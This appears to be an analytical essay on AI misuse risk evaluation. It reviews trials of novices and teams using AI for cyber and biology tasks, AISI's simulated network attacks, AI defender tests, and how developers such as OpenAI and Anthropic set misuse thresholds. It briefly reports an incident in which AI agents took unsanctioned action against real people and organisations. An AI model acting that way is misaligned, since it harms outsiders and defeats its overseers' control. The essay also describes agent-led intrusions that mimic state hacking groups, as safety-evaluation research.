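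The novices had trouble telling good answers from bad. When those with AI were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without AI. Such unreliable confidence is a poor basis for checking an agent's work. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, as one would expect if their own corrections were often wrong.

On a long virology task, novices did no better with AI than without it, scoring 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave both groups the paper containing the key method. If so, much of AI's value on other tasks may have come from finding information, which doesn't help someone who already has it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is not very reliable.

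Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't establish that novices with AI are generally as capable as experts. The tasks were also entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a separate trial of hands-on laboratory work with 153 participants.

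Other studies of AI and dangerous weapons have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic found no significant uplift for 30 people using Claude 3, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold. Better models could account for this increase even if people contributed no more than before.

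### How competition teams share the work

People often hand over more of the work than they intend to. Before the university competition, 80% of the participants studied expected to work with the AI by trial and error. During the competition, they most often gave the assistant an entire challenge and asked for a solution.

The results of delegating depended on expertise, including with AI. Participants who had solved more security problems with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27% for those who had solved fewer. Among people who knew little about security but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% scored intermediate or high. Among those who lacked both security knowledge and AI experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. An assessor who judges operators only by their knowledge of the field could therefore underestimate some of them.

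People with more security knowledge gave the assistant better information. The challenge author reviewed six conversations and found that stronger players shared their theories about a problem and picked out the relevant error messages and results. Weaker players tended to start with too little context and then follow a wrong idea for a long time. Some repeatedly asked for the whole solution, which worked 13% of the time.

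These comparisons show associations, and people with more AI experience may also have been better at solving problems in general. Tang and colleagues had only three participants with expert security knowledge. Participants rated their own expertise, and a single researcher classified the conversations.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the standard track of a larger student competition, held in 2025, in which teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges. Teams could direct an AI through conversation, build an agent that worked without human intervention, or combine the two.

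| Way of working | Teams | Average challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human directs the AI in conversation | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The combined teams' results are weaker evidence that people improve on agents than they first appear. There were only three such teams, and the averages imply that two solved nine challenges and the third solved five, no better than the agents alone. Teams also chose how to work. As Xi and colleagues warn, those that built agents probably had more experience, so the differences don't measure the effect of human involvement.

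The results varied by type of challenge. On reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, the agents alone solved none of the challenges, while the combined teams succeeded in 4 of 9 attempts. On web challenges, the agents alone had a higher success rate than the teams. In the university competition, reverse engineering was also the only category in which agents did worse than people, and the expert's intervention solved a problem of this type. Small samples make each result weak, but together they suggest that human help is most useful where an agent has to interpret something unfamiliar.

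Most of the people directing an AI in conversation did not provide this kind of help. Xi and colleagues had an AI classify 48 conversations. In 60% of them, the person relied on the model to lead, and these conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. The person and the model reasoned together in only 15% of the conversations, over about ten exchanges. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12.

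### Hack The Box's competition data

The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day contest in November 2025 in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others.

That ratio probably exaggerates the effect of AI because teams chose whether to use agents, and casual entrants are less likely to make the effort to set one up. OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 46% of the human-only teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 73% of the AI teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the AI advantage fell to 1.7 times, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Comparing only top teams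 removes many of the casual entrants, but the top teams that used AI may still have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

Hack The Box found that the benefits of AI varied with skill. AI helped some weaker teams solve more challenges, but low-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The advantage was greatest, at 3.89 times, for mid-level teams on medium-difficulty challenges. The best team overall, which had no AI, solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

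The company sells training to the people it says are still important, so it has an interest in finding that human skill matters. The weaker teams' problems do resemble those in the university competition, where the researchers had no such interest. But people supervised the AI teams throughout, so there is no result for the agents alone.

Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 competition. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of correct solutions. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this association doesn't prove that agents caused the stronger results. Still, the association suggests that capable people find agents useful, so it is risky to assume that expert attackers will work without them.

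### What clean challenges leave out

Capture-the-flag challenges have little messiness for a human operator to remove, because their goals are clear and a computer can check the answers immediately. Missing goals and missing checks are among the problems an operator could help with most, so these contests may underestimate how much people would contribute to real work.

The synergy ratio also can't be higher than 1 when a contest is so easy that an agent alone solves every challenge, however skilled the operator is. The latest agents solve all of RAND's challenges alone. According to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, five of eight AI-agent teams had already solved 19 of 20 challenges in another Hack The Box contest in April 2025. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

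A direct test of the discount would compare an agent working alone on clean tasks with the same agent helped by an operator on messy tasks of equal length. Suppose the agent alone succeeds on 80% of the clean tasks and 40% of the messy ones. With a slope of 1, that is a discount factor of 6. The factor falls to 4 if a novice raises the success rate on messy tasks to 50%, and to 1.7 if an expert raises it to 70%. None of the studies above makes this comparison, so they don't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

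### When the operator adds little

If novices add nothing to an agent, the argument for reducing the discount fails for them, but this doesn't make the agent safe. In the earlier worked example, the full discount factor was 6.7 and the misuse threshold was 8 hours, so an agent with a 54-hour horizon would reach the threshold without any human help. If horizons double every 5.7 months, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a successor with a 54-hour horizon in about a year.

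A person with no useful skill still matters, because they choose to cause harm, pick the target and pay for the agent. RAND's re-test shows that some tasks require little else from the person. An unskilled person can be more dangerous with a model that does well alone than with one that needs an expert's guidance, even though they add less to the model's performance.

Data on real misuse are consistent with this. Anthropic found that the most skilled actors are no longer the only ones who work across every stage of a cyberattack. Among the actors it observed using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. These ratings are Anthropic's own and cover only activity it detected, so better detection could explain some of the increase. They also don't show how often the attacks succeeded, which depends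 partly on defenders and other obstacles outside the attacker's control.

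## Messiness that attackers cannot remove

Some obstacles stay messy however well an attacker briefs an AI, divides its work or chooses a pathway. The four kinds that matter most for misuse are physical work that takes practised skill, opponents who respond, irreversible mistakes, and the need for secrecy.

| Kind of messiness | Briefing the AI | Dividing the work | Choosing another pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
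| Physical skill | Instructions don't replace practice | Someone still has to carry out each piece by hand | Helps if a pathway avoids hands-on work |
| Opponents who respond | The operator can't know in advance what they will do | Their response to one piece can spoil the others | Helps if a weaker target will do |
| Mistakes that nobody can undo | Helps if the operator knows which steps are risky | The operator can't send a failed piece back | Helps if a pathway leaves room for failure |
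| Secrecy | The operator can't safely ask people who have the facts | Fewer people can safely take on the pieces | Rarely helps, since most pathways need secrecy until the harm is done |

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that tested physical skill in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most of them were undergraduates. The trial gave 77 of them the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

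Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

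We can infer little about whether AI helped from so few completions. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

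The trial is more informative about how many novices could finish with AI. Four of 77 did, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%. Access to mid-2025 models therefore didn't enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks.

The researchers pooled results across the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, so it would be wrong to multiply the single-task gain across three tasks and infer a nearly threefold effect.

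The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. With more time, some of these participants might have finished the sequence.

The results also suggest that a lack of hands-on practice only partly explains why novices fail. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, yet over half of the participants managed it without AI. They found assembling DNA much harder, and on that task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Part of the difficulty was therefore a lack of correct information, which better models could supply. However, both groups rated YouTube as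 more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some techniques better by watching than by reading.

Hong and colleagues warn against taking their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not arrive until its last weeks. Only a trial with current models could show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results has narrowed.

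The British government had already drawn a more alarming conclusion in December 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, summarises two years of testing by AISI. One of the findings listed is that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The summary gives no completion rates for this work, so it's unclear how far its finding conflicts with the trial's.

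### AISI's simulated networks

Cyber tests have mostly left out opponents who respond. AISI's 32-step network attack covers about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI published further results in May and December.

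| Published | Network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 32-step attack | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 32-step attack | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 32-step attack | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Second network | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
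| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three completions to six on the 32-step attack could be chance, since each count comes from only ten attempts. The December results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

Zero Energy is also a harder network. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, gave it stronger protections and planted no attack route, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Someone who treats a network's strength as lasting messiness could make the same mistake.

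Several conditions favoured the models. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, technology journalist Vishal Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows. The network had no cloud services, real users or ageing systems, which makes it unlike most companies' networks, though not necessarily easier to attack.

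Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks some malicious activity, but nobody watched or responded to the alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team would have had that long to notice the intrusion, disconnect machines and change passwords. A model facing such a team might need to work more slowly to avoid notice, or to recover after losing access, and a test in which nobody responds to alerts doesn't measure whether it can do either.

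Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the same limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But many organisations don't have one. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks without human help.

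There is some evidence that the ability to avoid detection is improving more slowly than other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short security challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two testers probably use the word for different levels of protection.

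### Tests with live defenders

RAND's researchers recommended testing agents against active defenders, and a few such tests exist. Three come from overlapping teams at the security company Alias Robotics and its partners. All three used AI agents as defenders, so none shows how an attacking agent would fare against an experienced human team.

The earliest of these studies, *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), measured attack and defence side by side in 23 matches between pairs of AI teams. Each team had 15 minutes to protect one machine and break into the other team's identical machine. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages below are shares of the 46 team results.

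| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the opponent never got in | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that defenders have an advantage only if they are allowed to interrupt the service they are protecting. When defenders had to keep it running, the difference between the success rates of attack (28.3%, or 13 teams) and defence (23.9%, or 11 teams) was not statistically significant. But a comparison this small could miss a sizeable advantage for either side. The study also included no matches without defenders, so it can't show how much a defender lowers an attacker's chances.

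Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour at a time and counted the flags it captured (pieces of data that prove access to a machine).

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
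| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use others with the same weakness. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, but that result probably overstates what a working organisation could achieve. On the larger network, the defenders changed the firewall rules so drastically that every server became unreachable, which would disrupt much of a company's own business.

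Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from a company that runs military and government exercises. They gave the defender administrator access and a 30-minute head start. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a business network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model from Alias Robotics detected the attacker ten times faster but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It had failed to change the passwords and locked itself out.

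In a follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 against AI defenders. All ten attacks on a business network succeeded, while all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. In eight of the successful attacks, the attacking agents took over the software the defenders used to manage and protect the network, then used it to control other machines.

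The defenders may not have caused the ten failures. An unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military network of this kind, compared with 4 hours for a business network. Each run in the follow-up lasted about 6 hours, so the attackers might have failed even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans.

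A defender's effect in these tests ranges from almost nothing to complete prevention, so the tests don't support a single discount factor for opponents who respond. They also used older attacking models than the ones that completed Zero Energy.

Human defenders noticed AI agents in one real case, though the defenders were not the target. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test. The team found that agents had already taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so the detection came too late to prevent it.

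### Mistakes that end the attempt

A defender who notices an attack can turn an ordinary failure into a permanent one. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability e of ending the whole effort, for example through an arrest or the loss of something irreplaceable. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

| Share of failures that end the effort | Eventual success if each attempt has a 30% chance | Eventual success if each attempt has a 5% chance |
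|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | Certain |
| 10% | 81% | 34% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| All | 30% | 5% |

With a slope of 1, unlimited retries multiply the agent's horizon by 1/e, where e is the fraction of failures that end the effort. The effective horizon is ten times as long if one failure in ten ends the effort, twice as long if half do, and unchanged if all do. These multipliers are upper limits because they assume unlimited time and independent attempts, while agents often fail the same task repeatedly.

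Dividing the work doesn't solve this problem. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting a defender, the chance of at least one alert is 48%, whoever carries out the steps. Checking a result afterwards is also too late if the attempt itself does the damage, so the operator has to spot the dangerous step in advance.

The share of failures that end the effort varies greatly between fields. Someone attacking weakly protected companies may lose only one target when an attempt fails. In physical work, a failure can use up scarce materials or weeks of preparation, or injure the person doing it. One such loss doesn't always end the effort, but a few may exhaust the person's resources.

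### How secrecy adds to the mess

Secrecy can prevent an operator from removing some of METR's 16 messiness factors, though it is not one of them itself. A lawful team can rehearse on a copy of the real system, hire a specialist for a step it can't manage, and ask a supplier for help when something goes wrong. People planning a serious crime risk exposure by doing any of these things, so their work can be messier than a lawful project of the same length.

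The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. An operator who removed four of eight messiness factors cut the discount factor from 6.7 to 1.4. If secrecy then prevented midway checks and made mistakes irreversible, the messiness score would rise from 4 to 6, and the discount factor would rise to 3.0. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to 4 hours instead of 8.5, below the 8-hour threshold.

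The laboratory trial reproduced only some of these restrictions. To imitate someone learning without outside help, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post to them. But they provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and arranged for an outside company to analyse some of the participants' work within a day. Participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. Novices working in secret would have to obtain the laboratory, materials and analysis without attracting attention, and join the tasks together, so they would probably do worse than the trial's participants in the same eight weeks.

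AI can also make secrecy easier. A person can ask a model questions they wouldn't dare ask a colleague, and agents can do work that would otherwise need accomplices. If a company hosts the model, it may detect the misuse, as Anthropic did when it identified the GTG-1002 campaign from the group's use of Claude. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers avoids that risk. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects such models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests they are four to six months behind the leading models.

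AI may also help attackers hide who they are. In *Synthetic APTs*, the agents had instructions to imitate five known hacking groups linked to governments. In the ten successful attacks, between 55% and 80% of the agents' techniques matched the documented habits of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that investigators could mistake such an attack for the real group's work. If they are right, a failed attack may be less likely to lead back to the person behind it. But investigators also use other evidence, so a close match doesn't establish that they would blame the wrong group.

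### Skilled attackers and cheap retries

Someone who favours a smaller discount could reply that skilled actors can handle some of this messiness themselves, so the AI has to supply only what they lack. For example, a trained biologist already has laboratory skills, and a professional hacking group already knows how to avoid attention.

They could add that attackers often lose little when an attempt fails. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI agents can search large numbers of systems and quickly change tactics, while defenders have to coordinate between teams and avoid disrupting the services they protect. The cost of the Zero Energy attacks supports this point. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about $17,000. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

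The reply is convincing when the attackers are skilled criminals who will accept any victim. They can do the work that needs judgement themselves, use AI for the rest and move on to another victim after a failure. Much of the messiness in this section is therefore either something they can handle or of little importance to them.

Retrying helps much less against a single well-guarded target. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the route the attacker used and watch for another try, and cheap computing doesn't make up for that. Retries are also useless when the agent has almost no chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so an attacker would have gained far more by waiting for a better model than by paying for more runs.

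The reply also doesn't apply to physical work by novices. Participants in the laboratory trial could repeat each task without paying for materials or fearing discovery, but time and ability still limited them, and about 95% of those with AI didn't complete the core sequence.

Skill also removes only the messiness it applies to. A trained biologist may not know how to acquire controlled materials without attracting attention, and an expert hacker still can't predict how a particular security team will respond. Actors who have most of the necessary abilities are rare, and many of them need AI less. A government weapons programme, for example, can hire specialists and test its work in secret, so the need for secrecy hinders it relatively little. But it may already be able to cause the harm without AI, in which case AI mainly makes the work faster or cheaper.

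## How a misuse threshold should be set

How much messiness an attacker can remove depends on who the attacker is and what they are trying to do, so no single discount suits every kind of misuse. An assessor can set a separate threshold for each combination of actor and harm.

### A procedure

1. Name the actor and the harm. "Cybercrime" is too broad, but "a skilled criminal group that will accept any victim breaks into small companies" is specific enough.
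2. List the pathways from that actor to that harm, describing each by the kinds of work it involves.
3. Estimate how many hours of skilled work the actor would need from the AI on each pathway, and mark which messy features the actor can remove.
4. Measure the AI on that work, with the briefing, tools and checks this actor could provide.
5. Discount only for messiness that the actor can't remove and the tests left out.
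6. Multiply each pathway's hours by its discount factor and use the lowest result as the threshold.

If the assessor overlooks an easy pathway, the threshold will be too high, so outside experts should look for omissions. When it is unclear whether an actor can remove a messy feature, the cautious choice is to assume they can, because this makes the discount smaller and brings safeguards in earlier.

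Good tests can make the discount unnecessary. If a cyber test includes live defenders, for example, the measured horizon already reflects them.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes something similar. It compares an actor's skills, money and equipment to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. Evaluators would record which bottleneck the AI removes for a particular actor and which human tasks and physical constraints remain. They would also ask whether the same ability helps defenders.

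Biology shows why it matters which work the tests cover. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people with only the internet. But the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the core sequence of tasks. Testing only the writing would miss the laboratory work, which novices found hardest.

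### A 40-hour example

Suppose a skilled group needs an AI to do work that would take a professional 40 hours. In the earlier worked example, the discount factor was 6.7 with all eight messy features present and 1.4 after the operator removed four. The table uses an assumed doubling time of four months for horizons, a little shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

| Approach | Discount factor | Threshold | Time after a model reaches 40 hours |
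|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 40 hours | None |
| Discount for residual messiness | 1.4 | 56 hours | 2 months |
| Uniform discount | 6.7 | 268 hours | 11 months |

If the group can remove those four features, the uniform discount delays safeguards by about nine months. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the delay would be about 13 months.

A developer can announce a uniform discount in advance and apply it to every model, which leaves little room to argue with an inconvenient result. The procedure requires more judgement, so a developer eager to release a model could make assumptions that favour release. Publishing the assumptions before testing would reduce this risk.

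But a uniform discount is too large for the group in the example, and may be too small for a novice doing physical work in secret. It also produces a threshold that nobody can currently test. No task in METR's or AISI's suites is longer than 30 hours, so even a 40-hour threshold requires some extrapolation. A 268-hour threshold is nearly nine times as long as 30 hours, and a model could pass it unnoticed.

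An assessor could reasonably skip the discount for actors who can remove most of the mess. Skipping it brings safeguards in only two months earlier than the procedure does, and a factor of 1.4 is smaller than the usual twofold uncertainty in a measured horizon. The procedure is more useful when a lot of messiness remains.

The threshold depends on the actor. A novice might need the AI to do 60 hours of the work and be able to remove only two messy features. That gives a discount factor of 3.0 and a threshold of 180 hours, which a model would reach about seven months after it reached 56 hours. Safeguards should normally follow the lower threshold, unless the skilled group could already cause the harm without AI.

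### Double counting

The right adjustment also depends on where the threshold came from. The 40 hours in the example are an estimate of how much skilled work the AI must do. Suppose instead that testers gave people a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours, and half of them completed a realistic, messy version of the whole job. A 40-hour threshold set from that result would already account for both the job's messiness and the help people gave the model.

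Multiplying that threshold by 6.7 would count the messiness twice. The assessor would treat models up to 268 hours as safe, even though people had already succeeded with a 40-hour model. Lowering the threshold because operators can help would also be a mistake, since the trial already included their help.

If the trial differed from the real threat, the assessor still needs to adjust, but only for those differences. For example, participants may have had a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy.

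### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds

Several of the developers' thresholds already describe what people can do with a model. The table summarises definitions from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Threshold | Who acts | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Help them create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
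| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model connected to equipment | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
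| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit |

None of these definitions includes a messiness discount. Where a definition concerns people using the model, evidence from people doing realistic work needs no further discount for the messiness already present in that work. But a developer that relies on a written test still has to judge how well the answers carry over to real work.

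OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is different because the model must work without human intervention, so an assessor who relied on clean benchmarks would have reason to apply the full discount. Testing the model against well-defended systems, with only a broad goal to follow, would include much of the messiness that clean benchmarks leave out.

OpenAI could still allow for messiness when it interprets results. For automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a danger level. It can then order deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. However, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests, so outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the thresholds reflect messiness.

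The one general correction OpenAI describes is upward. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model could do in real misuse, because people keep finding better ways to use a given model. METR treated its projected horizons as rough upper limits on real-world ability. Both can be right. Better software can raise a model's score while messy conditions lower its real-world performance, so an assessor has to estimate the two effects separately.

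Anthropic's experience is a reason not to rely on a precise correction factor. An earlier version of its policy required a sixfold safety buffer for scaling. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its methods could not give confident predictions for the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The current policy doesn't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is honest about the uncertainty but makes the company's judgements harder to check.

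These definitions may change. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Two meanings of marginal risk

U.S. government guidance assesses misuse by marginal risk, which CSIS sums up as how much risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the guidance as voluntary. CSIS likens its own proposal to NIST's approach.

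That question sets a baseline for comparison, but an assessor who asks it still has to judge how well a benchmark score carries over to messy work, and so whether to discount it.

The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved forward with each release, each new model might add only a little to the one before, and the total danger could grow large without any model crossing the threshold.

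The companies also use "marginal risk" to mean something else. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections, but only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

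This kind of adjustment has nothing to do with messiness, so a developer that used both to relax its safeguards should report them separately.

### Testing people and AI together

Trials of people using AI on messy work can replace much of the guesswork in the discount if they are large enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

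That choice strongly affects the size of the trial. If 5% of people succeed without AI, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 76 people in each group, almost exactly the size of the groups in the laboratory trial. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 715 in each group. A trial designed to detect a fivefold uplift could therefore easily miss a doubling, which might still matter if many people were attempting the harm.

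Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest treating the uplift ratio as infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and giving the model the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial this could cause false alarms. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 participants working without it will succeed.

Human trials can take months, by which time developers may have released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression to past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Developers would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. If the past trials used messy tasks, the regression would in effect estimate the discount from data. But few suitable trials exist so far, and predictions would become unreliable once new models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks.

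A single average would also hide differences between operators. CSIS recommends that government bodies coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

### Acting too late or too early

Even good trials will leave the discount uncertain, so an assessor has to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse.

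In a simple model of the threshold, let L be the loss from each month in which a dangerous model lacks safeguards, and E the loss from each month of unnecessary safeguards. The expected loss is lowest if safeguards begin when the probability that models are already dangerous reaches E/(E + L).

In the 40-hour example, suppose the assessor is sure that the right discount factor is between 1.4 and 6.7, and thinks the danger is equally likely to begin at any time in the nine months between the dates those two factors imply. If acting too early and acting too late are equally bad, the best threshold is about 120 hours. If acting too late is nine times as bad, safeguards should begin when there is a 10% chance that the danger has begun, at about 65 hours. So when acting too late is much worse, the best threshold is close to the one given by the smallest plausible discount.

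OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Preparation has to begin even earlier. If safeguards take four months to build and horizons double in that time, work for a 56-hour threshold should start when horizons reach 28 hours. OpenAI says it will begin such work when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision.

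Restricting models early has drawbacks too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Defenders may also lose access to useful tools. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to the maintainers of Linux.

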